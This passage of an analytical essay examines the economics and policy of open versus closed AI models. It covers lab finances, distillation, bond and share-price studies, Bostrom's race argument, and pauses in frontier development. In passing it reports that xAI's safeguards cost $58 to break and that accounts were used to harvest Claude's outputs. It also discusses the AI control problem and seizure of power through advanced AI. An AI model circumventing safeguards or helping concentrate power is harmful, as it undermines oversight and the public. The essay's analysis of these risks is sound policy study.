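Even a profitable lab has little room to cut prices. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026), Anthropic has purchase and lease commitments of $900.9 billion, nearly all for computing. About $70.7 billion falls due in the year after September 2026. If annual revenue were 13% below October's rate, it would not cover those payments, let alone salaries. Franzen reports that 80% of Anthropic's revenue depends on usage and that much of it comes without long-term commitments, so customers could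 cause such a fall quickly. Anthropic is still unlikely to miss payments in the short run, because its revenue is growing and it has a cash reserve that Mowshowitz puts at $131 billion.

### High margins at the top, more value below

Nathan Lambert thinks both sides are partly right, about different parts of the market. In an early 2026 essay in his newsletter, Interconnects, he predicts that people who rely on coding agents will keep paying far more for the best model because they can see that it gets more work done. He would pay $2,000 a month himself. He expects the leading closed labs to become an oligopoly like today's cloud companies, with OpenAI and Anthropic each worth $2 trillion to $10 trillion in five to ten years.

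Lambert also expects the same labs' API businesses to decay. He predicts that they will delay offering their best models through an API, to save computing capacity for their most profitable products and make the models harder to copy. He also expects many businesses to find an open model that is good enough for one repetitive task and keep using it. He thinks the total value of the market for open models will greatly exceed that of OpenAI and Anthropic combined, but that many companies will share it.

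Lambert expects competition to push prices in each layer of the open market down to commodity levels. If it does, most of the value will go to the businesses that use the models, and the companies that train them may earn very little. Open developers could then go bankrupt even if the open market is huge.

Lambert also says that a shortage of computing power and heavy subsidies will shape prices in the near term, which makes today's margins hard to interpret. An open model limits a closed lab's price only if hosts can serve everyone who wants to switch. Hosts can't do this while chips are scarce, as Moonshot showed when it paused K3 subscriptions. Some of Anthropic's margin may therefore come from the shortage and not from the quality of its service. If so, labs will find it harder to profit when computing power is plentiful.

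### Whether rivals can copy a closed model

A closed lab earns the most before rivals match its model, so anything that helps them catch up sooner reduces its profit. Distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers, could help them do this cheaply, because they would pay for the answers but not the research behind them. It would also weaken the lab's advantage from private data, because the answers reflect some of what the lab learned from its users.

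In February 2026, Anthropic accused Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax of doing this on an industrial scale. According to Taboga, it alleged that they had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts for some 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed about 3.4 million of these to Moonshot and said they targeted agents' reasoning, tool use and coding. K3's strongest reported results were later in these same areas.

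Moonshot has neither confirmed nor denied that such data went into K3, and Taboga says the claims are disputed and no one has ruled on them. The number of exchanges is plausible for distillation. But Moonshot had good reason to concentrate on agents and coding anyway, because customers pay for them. The match between the alleged questions and K3's strengths is therefore weak evidence that the exchanges produced those strengths.

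Researchers also disagree about how much distillation can achieve. One analyst cited by Taboga thinks it may let Chinese labs match benchmark scores they couldn't have reached on their own. In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), Lambert calls distillation helpful but "not a panacea", and doesn't expect restrictions on it to determine how far behind open models are.

The skills a model learns by copying another model's answers may not carry over to long tasks. The copying model learns from the situations the original gets into. Once it makes a mistake of its own, its training examples may not cover the situation that results, and further mistakes become more likely. A model trained by reinforcement learning has practised in the situations its own mistakes create, so it has had a chance to learn how to recover.

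Suppose an imitator has an independent probability *ε* of departing from the original's path at each step. The chance that it departs at least once in *T* steps is 1 − (1 − *ε*)^*T*. If *ε* is 1%, this chance is about 10% for 10 steps, 63% for 100 and 95% for 300. If another model slips just as often but recovers from nine slips in ten, its chance of at least one lasting error is only about 10% over 100 steps and 26% over 300. The two models would look almost the same on a short benchmark.

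This fits the finding that open models lag further behind on long tasks than on short ones, though that could have other causes. The argument applies only to a developer that stops at imitation. A lab can instead distill a closed model and then train the result by reinforcement learning. Distillation gives the lab a cheaper starting point, but it still has to pay for the reinforcement learning.

Closed labs can make copying harder. They already hide or summarise the reasoning a model produces before its answer, which is the most useful material for copying the model. They also slow down or block accounts that seem to be harvesting answers. Lambert expects labs to delay releasing models through the API, which would give more protection, but they would lose API sales during the months when they have no open competitor.

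### Why companies give models away

Companies that publish models they spent millions to build often do so to help sell something else. Alibaba publishes its Qwen models and charges companies for hosting and running them on its cloud, as Xu and colleagues note. Nvidia publishes the Nemotron models, and more use of AI increases demand for its chips. When Meta was still publishing Llama, Mark Zuckerberg said that "selling access to AI models isn't our business model".

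Another reason is to attract developers. By August 2026, people had published more than 150,000 modified versions of Qwen models on Hugging Face. Their experiments can show Alibaba what works, reveal faults, and produce training data for the next version. Developers who know Qwen well may also prefer to stay with it.

Companies that are behind risk less by releasing their models openly, and they have more to gain. A lab without a famous product can't charge much for access, so it gives up little revenue by publishing the weights. Lambert adds that Chinese labs need to be seen keeping up with the best models in order to raise money. Open release may also win them foreign customers who don't want to send data to China.

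State support can help cover labs' costs. According to Taboga, Chinese labs benefit from state-guided investment funds, public spending on computing infrastructure, and vouchers that reduce what companies pay for computing power and AI services. He warns that this support doesn't prove any particular low price is subsidized, since efficient engineering and commercial strategy can also lower prices.

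*Competing for the Future of AI* (Jamison and Yu, 2026) tried to estimate how much of the motive for open release is immediate. Jamison and Yu collected monthly data on how many developers built on 95 open models from Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek, OpenAI and Alibaba's Qwen team between July 2023 and October 2025. They scored each model's openness from 0 to 1, based on its licence, its disclosure of training data and four other features.

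Jamison and Yu assume that a company makes its model more open until the next step would cost as much as it brings in. The benefit includes what the company earns now from having more developers and the future value of a better next model. Jamison and Yu found that the immediate benefit covered less than half of the cost, and they attribute the rest to the future benefit. Only Qwen had a clearly positive short-run return. In their data, having 100 more developers was associated with a gain of about 0.05 in the quality of the next model, on an index where the best model scored 0.575.

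Jamison and Yu also found that openness attracts fewer extra developers as a model gets better. Their equation implies that above about 0.43 on the quality index, more openness goes with less adoption. They suggest that the best models need expensive hardware, so fewer people can use the freedom to modify them. This would help explain why companies that are catching up are often the most open.

The "less than half" estimate is fragile, and Jamison and Yu call their estimates preliminary. They couldn't observe the cost of openness, so they inferred it by assuming a value of 2.5 for each developer gained. In the next step, they estimated that value at 0.03. When they tried to repeat the two steps until the numbers agreed, the calculation was unstable. Every model in their data also had downloadable weights, so the differences in openness came from factors such as licences and data. The study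 therefore provides little evidence about the decision to publish the weights in the first place.

The method also can't show that the future benefits will arrive. It assumes that companies choose sensibly, so whatever the immediate benefit doesn't cover is "long-run value" by definition. A company that published its models for prestige, or because its managers were too optimistic, would look the same in the data as one making a wise investment.

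In the mathematical model by Xu and colleagues, customers gain experience with one developer's AI model, and the developer's best degree of openness depends on how much that experience is worth. Openness makes the developer's AI model easier to adapt, but some of what the developer publishes also makes a later rival's easier to adapt.

| Value of the customer's experience | Strategy | Fee | Openness |
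|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Harvest: earn as much as possible before the customer leaves | High | Full |
| Medium | Defend: keep the customer by making the rival harder to adopt | High | Restricted |
| High | Dominate: encourage heavy use so that the customer stays | Low | Partial, but greater than under Defend |

In this model, if the developer would otherwise have chosen Dominate, even a small government subsidy for customers' use of AI can lead it to restrict openness and raise its fee by more than the subsidy. China's vouchers are roughly this kind of subsidy, although Chinese labs have kept publishing weights. The developer in the model charges for use even when it is fully open, so the results fit Moonshot's licence for large hosts better than an AI model that anyone may sell without paying the developer.

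### Whether open release can last

Companies with another profitable business can afford to release their models openly for a long time. Taboga cites a Stanford estimate that the computing for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B cost about $170 million. That is about 0.2% of Nvidia's revenue in one recent quarter, but more than half of Moonshot's annual recurring revenue. Training can be much cheaper. DeepSeek put the cost of V3 at $5.6 million, excluding earlier research, though some analysts doubt its figures. Either way, a lab that sells little besides its models depends far more on investors.

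A lab that releases its models openly can try to earn more from each release. Moonshot charges $15 per million output tokens for K3, more than three times the price of GLM-5.2. Moonshot's early hosted access and its licence terms for large hosts can also bring in more money, but they make the release a little less open.

A company can also stop releasing its models' weights. Meta published the weights of its Llama models through 2025, but in April 2026 it introduced Muse Spark through its own applications and an API, without the weights. OpenAI keeps its best models closed and the gpt-oss models open. This mixed approach is probably easier to sustain, because a lab that publishes only weaker models keeps most of what it can charge for.

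Lambert expects Chinese open-weight labs to be the first to struggle to raise money, possibly before the end of 2026. He thinks the effect on their models would appear three to nine months later, so Kimi K3.1 Pro's strong results in October don't refute his prediction. In Interconnects, he also expects new ways of funding open models as governments and companies become reluctant to depend on a single supplier.

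If the leading open developers stopped publishing, their existing models would remain available but would fall another month behind closed models every month. Closed labs could raise their prices as the gap widened, so users would have good reason to keep open development going. In the earlier example, users gained $10.7 million a month from an open model that earned its developer nothing, and a small part of that gain could pay for a lot of training. But each user gets the lower price whether or not they contribute, so voluntary payments would probably fall short. Open models near the frontier may come to depend on funding from governments or from companies that make money from other products.

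## How financial markets reacted to open and closed releases

People who buy shares in AI companies or lend money for thirty years lose money if they misjudge how AI will change the economy, so economists have studied how bond and share prices moved when labs released new models. Long-term American interest rates have tended to fall around closed releases and rise around open ones. This may be because investors expect the two kinds of release to have different effects, but it could also be a coincidence.

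### How an event study works

An event study compares an asset's price shortly before and after many events of the same kind. The effect of a single event is hard to measure because other news moves prices at the same time. Suppose unrelated news typically moves an interest rate by 0.3 percentage points, up or down, over six weeks. Across 25 separate events, these movements mostly cancel, and the typical error in the average shrinks to 0.3/√25 = 0.06 points. An effect of 0.15 points would then be detectable, though it would be too small to detect in a single event.

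The method works only if nothing else that moves prices tends to happen at the same time as the events. Researchers usually compare the result with results from thousands of sets of randomly chosen "placebo" dates. The p-value is the chance of a result at least as extreme if the events had no effect, so a small p-value is evidence that the result was not pure luck.

The main studies use yields on US government bonds. A bond's yield is the annual return to someone who buys it today and holds it until the government repays it. When the price rises, the yield falls. At a yield of 4.25%, a promise of $100 in thirty years costs $28.69. At 4.15% it costs $29.53, about 3% more. That drop in yield is 10 basis points, where a basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point.

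### Why interest rates might reflect growth or catastrophe

In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argue that interest rates should rise if people expect AI either to make them much richer or to kill them. People have less reason to save now if they expect to be rich later or doubt they will be alive, so borrowers have to offer higher rates to attract lenders.

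In a simplified form, the real interest rate, meaning the rate after inflation, is roughly

*r* = *ρ* + *γg* + *δ* − *u*.

Here *ρ* is people's impatience, *g* is the growth they expect in consumption, and *γ* measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. *δ* is the yearly chance of an event that makes savings worthless, and *u* is the effect of uncertainty, which leads people to save more. If *γ* is 2, an extra percentage point of expected growth raises the rate by two points. An extra 1% yearly chance of either extinction or limitless abundance raises it by one point, because money would be useless in both cases.

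In *AGI and the EMH* (2023), the same three economists pointed out that real interest rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was probably decades away or markets were badly wrong. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth can take different forms. Some economic models support this objection, because growth that consists of new kinds of goods may leave people as keen to save as before.

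### The fall around closed releases

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) examined bond yields around 15 model release dates in 2023 and 2024, 13 for closed models and two for DeepSeek's open ones. From 15 trading days before a release to 15 after, the median yield fell by more than 10 basis points at most maturities (the time until a bond is repaid). The p-value was 0.04 for 30-year bonds and 0.15 for 10-year bonds. Yields moved in the same direction unusually often around releases, though the moves weren't unusually large.

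Andrews had thought that growth expectations might rise, and called the fall "very, very surprising" in MIT Sloan's *What the bond market has to say about generative AI*. Farboodi suggested that investors might expect AI to destroy jobs, or to enrich people who had invested in it at everyone else's expense, but she said they had no specific evidence for either explanation.

A July 2026 revision of the paper covers 30 release dates up to December 2025, all for closed models. Andrews and Farboodi divided the releases using predictions from Metaculus, a forecasting website. Yields fell clearly around the 17 releases where forecasters moved their expected date for general AI closer, and showed no significant change around the other 13. Disappointment with the pace of AI is therefore unlikely to explain the fall in yields.

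For the simple theory to explain an effect this large with *γ* at 2, the average release must have cut expected growth by 0.049 percentage points a year, or about 1.5 points over all 30 releases. Alternatively, it must have cut the yearly chance of catastrophe or limitless abundance by 0.098 points, or about 2.9 points in total. Andrews and Farboodi find these figures surprisingly large and consider several other explanations.

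### The opposite result for open releases

In *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, Björkegren (2026) repeated the exercise with many more open models. His sample has 23 open and 24 closed releases from November 2022 to August 2025. The open ones include models from Meta, Alibaba, Mistral and DeepSeek, as well as Google's Gemma and OpenAI's gpt-oss.

There were so many releases that the 15-day windows on either side often overlap. For example, OpenAI released the closed o1 on 5 December 2024 and Meta released the open Llama 3.3 the next day, so a simple comparison of prices could not separate their effects. Björkegren used a regression that estimates the average effect of open releases for each day before and after release, and does the same for closed releases. The regression assumes that effects add up when windows overlap, and it can separate the effects of open and closed releases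 only because many other releases came further apart.

Between 10 and 15 trading days after a closed release, 30-year yields were 13 to 18 basis points lower than 15 days before it, after allowing for the general trend. After an open release, they were 11 to 15 basis points higher. When Björkegren pooled all 47 releases, the effect was close to zero. The table gives his estimates for day 15 in basis points, with p-values in brackets.

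| Bond | Closed releases | Open releases | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government, 1 year | −9.8 (0.07) | −4.5 (0.50) | 5.3 (0.53) |
| Government, 10 years | −19.5 (under 0.01) | +12.8 (0.07) | 32.3 (under 0.01) |
| Government, 30 years | −17.6 (0.01) | +12.8 (0.06) | 30.4 (under 0.01) |
| Government, 30 years, protected against inflation | −9.6 (0.05) | +6.8 (0.17) | 16.4 (0.02) |
| Corporate, over 15 years | −14.6 (0.06) | +16.2 (0.04) | 30.8 (0.01) |

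The p-values are probably slightly too small. When Björkegren checked his method on placebo dates, ranges that should have contained the true value 95% of the time did so 91% to 92% of the time.

The gap between open and closed releases remained in most of his other checks, including when he used only releases from 2023 and 2024 and when he controlled for economic surprises, stock-market volatility and the tone of the news. It was smaller with five-day windows. When he dropped one or two releases of each kind, the gap was still visible but sometimes lost statistical significance. The rise around open releases is the weakest part of the result, because in several checks it was hard to distinguish from no effect.

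Open and closed models also differ in ability and origin, so Björkegren compared the releases on those traits too. Openness mattered most, and he found no consistent difference in market reaction between stronger and weaker models, between those near the frontier and those far behind it, or between Chinese and other open models. But only 9 of the 23 open releases were Chinese, and a real difference between such small groups could easily go unnoticed.

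Björkegren also found no clear difference when he split releases by Metaculus forecasts, whereas Andrews and Farboodi found a strong difference among closed releases. When they added 14 releases from Meta and DeepSeek, the pattern in their split remained but was less statistically significant. They didn't separate the open releases from the closed ones, so this result doesn't refute Björkegren's.

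### Rival explanations

For the simple theory to explain the market reactions, investors would have to believe that open releases bring faster growth, a greater risk of catastrophe or a better chance of limitless abundance, and that closed releases do the opposite. Some people think open models are more dangerous, but it is harder to see why a better closed model would make catastrophe less likely, unless investors believe that labs are in a race and that a closed lab's lead keeps the technology under control.

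We can't tell from a change in yields which of investors' beliefs changed, because yields depend on several at once, including expected growth and the perceived risk of catastrophe. The rise of about 7 basis points in inflation-protected yields around open releases is therefore consistent with both optimism and pessimism about open models. If *γ* is 2, investors may have come to expect 0.035 percentage points more growth a year, or 0.07 points more yearly risk of catastrophe. They may also have come to expect 0.1 points more growth and 0.13 points *less* risk.

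Another possible explanation is that investors expect open and closed models to benefit different people. *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (Maresca, 2026) describes an economic model in which AI raises growth from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero. In this model, AI shifts wealth towards people who own risky assets. The people whose saving determines the safe rate miss those gains and may expect to consume less, so they accept very low interest on their savings. A related argument is that wealthy people save more of what they gain, which also pushes rates down. If investors think closed models enrich shareholders while open ones spread the gains, yields should fall more around closed releases. This fits the earlier evidence that an open model moves money from labs to users, but it can't by itself explain a rise in yields around open releases.

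Investment could produce that effect. Large technology companies can pay for much of their AI spending from their own profits. An open model may encourage many other companies to buy computers and adapt it, and more of them would have to borrow. The extra demand for loans would raise interest rates. This explains the rise in rates around open releases but not the fall around closed ones, so it works best alongside the argument about who gains.

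Faster growth could also lower yields by raising tax revenue, which would make US government debt safer. Andrews and Farboodi found little support for this explanation, since the price of insurance against a US default showed no strong pattern around releases.

Expected inflation accounts for part of the gap. Björkegren found that it rose around open releases and fell around closed ones. The gap for inflation-protected bonds is a little over half the gap for ordinary bonds. Beliefs about growth or catastrophe affect interest rates after inflation, so they can directly explain only about that share of the gap.

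Finally, the releases may have coincided with other news that moved yields. For this to explain the opposite results, open releases would have to coincide with different news from closed ones. That is unlikely but possible with so few releases, all from a period when yields moved a great deal. The timing also raises slight doubt, because about three quarters of the eventual fall in 30-year yields had already happened by the day of a closed release. Leaks and early access for testers may explain this, but so could some other cause that came first.

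### Share prices after DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3

Share prices depend more directly on profits than bond prices do. Taboga compared share prices around two open releases, DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026. Zhipu develops Z.ai's GLM models, and MiniMax is another Chinese lab.

| | R1, 24–27 January 2025 | K3, 15–17 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
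| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet (Google) | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| Zhipu | No price | −35.1% |
| MiniMax | No price | −17.1% |

The overall American market fell by the same amount both times, but different stocks fell the most. Taboga interprets the R1 release as news about the cost of computing. DeepSeek claimed to have trained a leading model very cheaply, and it charged $2.19 per million output tokens while OpenAI charged $60 for o1-preview. If AI needed far less computing than investors had assumed, Nvidia would sell fewer chips.

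K3 came with no such claim and cost much more to use. Taboga reads its release as news that another supplier had reached the frontier. On this view, labs that sold similar models and little else had the most to lose. Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi also publish open models, but they have other businesses, and none of their shares fell by more than 1.3%. So the companies that suffered most from a strong open release may have been other developers of open models.

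The January figures fit his reading fairly well. Meta's shares rose, and it buys enormous numbers of chips and would benefit from needing fewer. But Alphabet and Microsoft buy them too, and their shares fell. The contrast with July is also incomplete, because Zhipu and MiniMax had no share price in January 2025, so there is no way to tell whether R1 would have hurt them as badly.

Both periods contained other important news. Companies were reporting earnings in both, and in July 2026 investors were also revaluing semiconductor shares while the war between the United States and Iran flared up again. Taboga did not subtract these effects and warns against treating the falls as caused by the releases. The releases may also have done more damage than the falls show, since good news elsewhere could have offset part of it. He also chose the dates using market commentary about when prices had reacted,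 which makes a large movement more likely to appear. The R1 period, for example, begins four days after the release.

The July figures are even weaker evidence about the effect of openness itself. The period Taboga studied includes the start of paid access to K3 but ends ten days before Moonshot published the weights. Investors knew the weights were coming, but a new closed competitor of the same quality might have caused a similar fall.

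### Risks, gains and profits

These studies provide almost no evidence on whether people can control the risks of open models. Björkegren's sample ends in August 2025, about a year before GLM-5.3, so it can't show how investors reacted once an open model could build advanced cyberattacks. Bond yields would also be a poor measure of most such harm. Attacks that cost the United States $30 billion a year would be a disaster for many victims, but the losses would equal only about 0.1% of the country's output and probably wouldn't visibly affect a 30-year yield.

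The bond results are a reason to take seriously the hypothesis that investors expect closed models to concentrate wealth more than open ones. Testing it would require evidence about what different groups expect to earn and save. Even then, researchers could learn little from American bond yields about workers or users in poorer countries.

Share prices could be better evidence of labs' profits, but the most important labs have not yet had publicly traded shares. Taboga therefore used OpenAI and Anthropic futures traded on cryptocurrency exchanges, which fell by 5.0% and 1.8% respectively around K3's release. These futures may be thinly traded, which would make their prices unreliable. Björkegren found signs that American technology shares did worse around open releases than closed ones in 2023 and 2024, but the estimates were too noisy to be conclusive. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns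 and AI Exposure* (2026) finds that shares closely tied to AI beat other shares around model releases, especially releases from leading labs. It counts Meta and DeepSeek among the leading labs, so its comparison doesn't isolate the effect of openness.

Investors can also be wrong. Nvidia's quarterly revenue nearly doubled in the year after R1, so anyone who sold its shares expecting demand for chips to collapse was mistaken. Better evidence may come if Anthropic's shares begin trading, because researchers could then measure how a closed lab's value changes after each release of a strong open model. They would need several years of releases to separate the effect from other news.

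## Whether limiting risk conflicts with sharing the gains

A lab that keeps its weights private can cut off people who misuse its model, but it also sets the price and decides who gets access. If it publishes the weights, users pay less and depend less on one company, but the lab can no longer stop criminals from using the model. Limiting risk can therefore seem to require leaving profit and power with a few labs.

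Each part of this dilemma holds only under certain conditions. Closed release keeps risks under control only if the developer has good safeguards, and xAI's cost only $58 to break. It concentrates profit only if labs face little competition, but closed labs also compete with each other. Open release spreads the gains to people who can use the weights or buy from someone who does, but it can create a new kind of dependence. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) compares China's free models with Huawei's expansion in telecoms: a company gives the weights away, sells the products around them, and profits because customers come to rely on it. Open release spreads danger only if people can use the model to do harm that they couldn't already do with another one.

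Limiting risk and sharing the gains conflict most over the release of a model that is better than any open one at something dangerous. A lab can openly release a much weaker model with little extra risk, and open models have so far matched most closed ones within a year.

### Bostrom's argument about races

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked how openness would affect the creation of AI far more capable than people. He considered the control problem, which is how to make such a system do what its designers intend, and the political problem, which is how to get whoever controls it to use it for the common good.

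His argument about control starts with the leading developer's advantage over its rivals, which comes from algorithms, data and computing power. If all developers publish their code and ideas, only data and computing power still separate them, so more of them end up close to the leader. Suppose the leader finishes a powerful system and then needs six months to build and test its controls. It could stay ahead if it had a one-year lead, but if its lead were only two months, a rival would overtake it, possibly a less careful one. A safety measure that makes the system slower or less capable creates the same problem.

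A tight race also has more developers near the front, and it takes only one to go ahead without safeguards. If each independently had a 5% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one did would be about 14% with three developers and 64% with twenty.

Openness makes it less likely that one company or small group will monopolise advanced AI, which Elon Musk gave as a reason for founding OpenAI. But it also makes worldwide coordination harder, because more people have to agree. Bostrom thought that if it ever became cheap to engineer a devastating organism and very expensive to defend against one, somebody in a world with many independent powers would eventually release one. He also doubted that many AI systems would keep each other in check, because systems built from the same published code might share a flaw, and because competition among modern humans did little to help the other hominid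 species.

Whether openness is good depends partly on whose interests count. Openness may speed up AI development. Almost 1% of the world's people die each year, so if superintelligent AI would greatly extend lives, even a small speed-up matters a lot to someone who mainly cares about people alive today. Someone who gives future generations equal weight should care much more about the risk of extinction.

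For example, suppose openness brings such an AI forward by a year, and the AI prevents nearly all deaths from then on. The speed-up saves about 1% of the people now alive. Someone who counts only people now alive could still favour openness if it also added half a percentage point to the risk of extinction, but should oppose it if it added two points. Someone who counts future generations equally would probably oppose it even at half a point. Bostrom expected openness to speed up AI development only modestly, so the real gain is likely to be smaller than in this example.

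Bostrom also thought openness could improve safety. Outside researchers may be less likely than a developer's own staff to fool themselves about whether a system is safe. Developers also have less reason to rush if they expect to share in the benefits whoever wins. But a promise of openness reassures rivals only if the developer can't withdraw it, and a company can easily stop publishing, as Meta showed in 2026. Bostrom tentatively judged that, for someone trying to minimise the risk of extinction, a tighter race would worsen both the control problem and the political problem.

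Bostrom was writing mainly about source code and research, so his argument applies only partly to model weights. Published weights give a rival a finished model to build on, but not the methods that produced it. A leader that released its best model would immediately shrink its lead, but today's leaders don't do this, and the strongest open releases come from companies behind them. Those releases mostly help other trailing developers, so more developers end up a few months behind the leaders.

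### Concentrated power

People who favour open release often reply that concentrated control is a catastrophic risk too. A company or government with by far the most capable AI might use it to take power and keep it. That could be as hard to reverse as publishing dangerous weights, so caution about irreversible steps doesn't always favour closed release.

A single government can disrupt access to a closed model worldwide. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, even inside the United States (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all its customers. According to *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026), the government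 lifted the controls nearly three weeks later, after Anthropic agreed to additional safeguards.

The power to withdraw a model is one of the main safety advantages of closed release, but in this case a government used it to cut off every customer, most of whom had done nothing wrong. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein called the directive "standardless" and said it rested on contested technical facts and personality conflicts. Anthropic had itself argued in its *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the government should be able to block the deployment of models that pose a significant risk of catastrophic harm, though it also warned against overly broad regulatory power.

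Companies that had downloaded an open model would have kept it whatever the government decided. That is valuable protection for customers, but much weaker protection against a seizure of power. A group attempting to seize power would probably have a private model much more capable than any open one, and far more chips to run it on. Bostrom pointed out that when everyone has the same algorithms, computing power matters more, so influence over AI tends to follow existing wealth and power. Open release may therefore stop a single lab from dominating without stopping a few governments and cloud companies from doing so.

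### Whether profits pay for safety

Closed labs also argue that they should be allowed to keep their profits because the money and influence help make AI safer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), calls this a "Race to the Top", in which other companies copy a successful company's good safety practices to compete for staff and customers. He says he asks recruits who choose Anthropic because of a particular practice to tell the companies they turned down, and that this almost always makes those companies more interested in the practice. He thinks this works best for the leading company, but admits that being ahead also accelerates the field.

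Mowshowitz replies in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Anthropic's strategy encourages other labs to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better practices. Amodei also accepts that a company could set an example from second place. If so, the argument supports letting a careful lab earn enough to stay near the front, but not necessarily protecting its lead.

Profits also allow a lab to spend on safety without obliging it to, and shareholders may want the money for something else. Lower profits could reduce safety research inside the labs, while open weights make it easier for universities and nonprofits to do such research. No study reviewed here measures which effect is larger.

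### How long a lab can afford to wait

Bostrom's concern about pausing became a practical question in autumn 2026. In September, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk, if labs used the time to study and improve their models. Amodei opposes stopping development altogether, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first.

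In November, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei proposed that labs wait 60 to 90 days after training a new frontier model before using it to help build the next one. This would slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of its own successors. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic itself adopted only a 14-day wait, and attributes the difference to the pressure on labs to keep pace and satisfy investors. Anthropic also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January.

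The proposed wait is two to three months, while most estimates put open models three to ten months behind the frontier. A single wait would use up part of a typical lead, but labs would wait again for each new frontier model. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates the total effect using a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In that model, a 60-day wait delays superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait delays it by 37. The delays are short because researchers would keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

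If open-weight developers outside the agreement kept up their pace, a 126-day delay would use up all of a four-month lead or about 60% of a seven-month one. A 37-day delay would use up 30% of the shorter lead or 17% of the longer one. Amodei's extra year would use up either lead.

But the outsiders might slow down too. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that limits on American labs would also slow Chinese companies, which would have less capable American models to draw on. If open developers lost one day for every two the leaders lost, the 126-day delay would reduce the lead by about two months, and an extra year would reduce it by six months. Distillation probably causes part of this dependence on American models, but researchers disagree about how much open developers rely on it.

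For the purposes of a pause, frontier labs probably have a longer lead than published estimates suggest, because those estimates mostly compare models on public sale. danielms (2026), in *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem*, argues that labs' internal models are far ahead at AI research, and that companies outside the frontier lack the computing power to use open models for recursive self-improvement. On this view, governments can stop frontier development without banning open weights. The writer works for a company that hosts open models and so has an interest in this conclusion, but the point about computing power is a good reason not to expect outsiders to overtake the labs during a pause of a few months.

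A pause of several years, by contrast, would give open developers time to reach the level at which the leaders stopped, and anyone with enough chips could continue from there. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so he concludes that such a slowdown would probably require an international agreement. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, wants development to stop and considers a 14-day wait for each generation of models hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that Anthropic needs six more generations of Claude to reach a critical level. The six waits would then add only 84 days, even if all research stopped during each one.

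A developer outside such an agreement does more damage to it by publishing its weights than by keeping them private, because publishing gives its progress to everyone else who hasn't signed. An agreement would therefore need to cover developers before they publish. That may be feasible for the most capable models, since inspectors can find a large data centre much more easily than copies of a file. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that the United States use its talks with China to draft joint guidelines on rapid AI progress and prepare ways to verify compliance.

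China may have its own reasons to limit open releases. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that Xi Jinping called for both open source and "security and controllability" in a July speech, and thinks the government has not yet decided how to balance them. Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, reported that Beijing was considering export restrictions that would cover open weights.

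### What different policies would do

Governments and labs can choose among policies that affect control and the division of the gains in different ways.

| Policy | Control it keeps or restores | Whose gains it shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Early access for defenders | Vetting, and time to repair software | Selected organisations benefit first, then everyone who installs the repairs |
| Delayed release of weights | Testing while the developer can still hold back | From users of open models to closed labs |
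| Vetted access | Vetting, monitoring and bans | From excluded users to approved ones |
| Export controls on closed models | Vetting by nationality | From foreign customers to rival suppliers |
| Export controls on chips | None over a finished model, but fewer people can train or run large ones | From foreign developers and chip makers to domestic labs |
| EU AI Act | Testing and risk reduction before release | Spares small open developers some costs |
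| Public computing capacity | Monitoring and filtering, if a public body hosts the model | To researchers and small firms, and to chip suppliers |
| Taxes and profit sharing | None, but the weights can stay private | From labs to the public or to other labs |

### Early, delayed and vetted access

Early access for defenders separates safety from the question of who profits more than other measures do. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to about 200 organisations, but anyone who updates their software benefits from fixes to the flaws those organisations found, without needing the weights, an account or any technical skill. Early access still favours the selected organisations, which can fix their own systems first and learn to use the model before their competitors.

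Delaying a release has a clearer cost to users. In the earlier example with a million lawyers and a million students, each month without an open model earned the closed lab an extra $8.5 million and cost users $10.7 million. A law that postponed every open release by two months would earn the lab an extra $17 million and cost users $21.4 million for each generation of models. The delay may be worth that cost if defenders use the time well, but closed labs would have a commercial reason to support the law even if defenders didn't.

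An American law that made developers get a licence before publishing weights might also conflict with freedom of speech. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) says it is unclear whether weights count as speech, but still recommends building constitutional protections into any licensing system. A lab that delays its own closed model avoids this problem. Constantin (2026) reports in *I take responsibility* that Amodei said Anthropic held Mythos back for four months. That delay cost Anthropic sales, whereas a forced delay of open models would have increased them.

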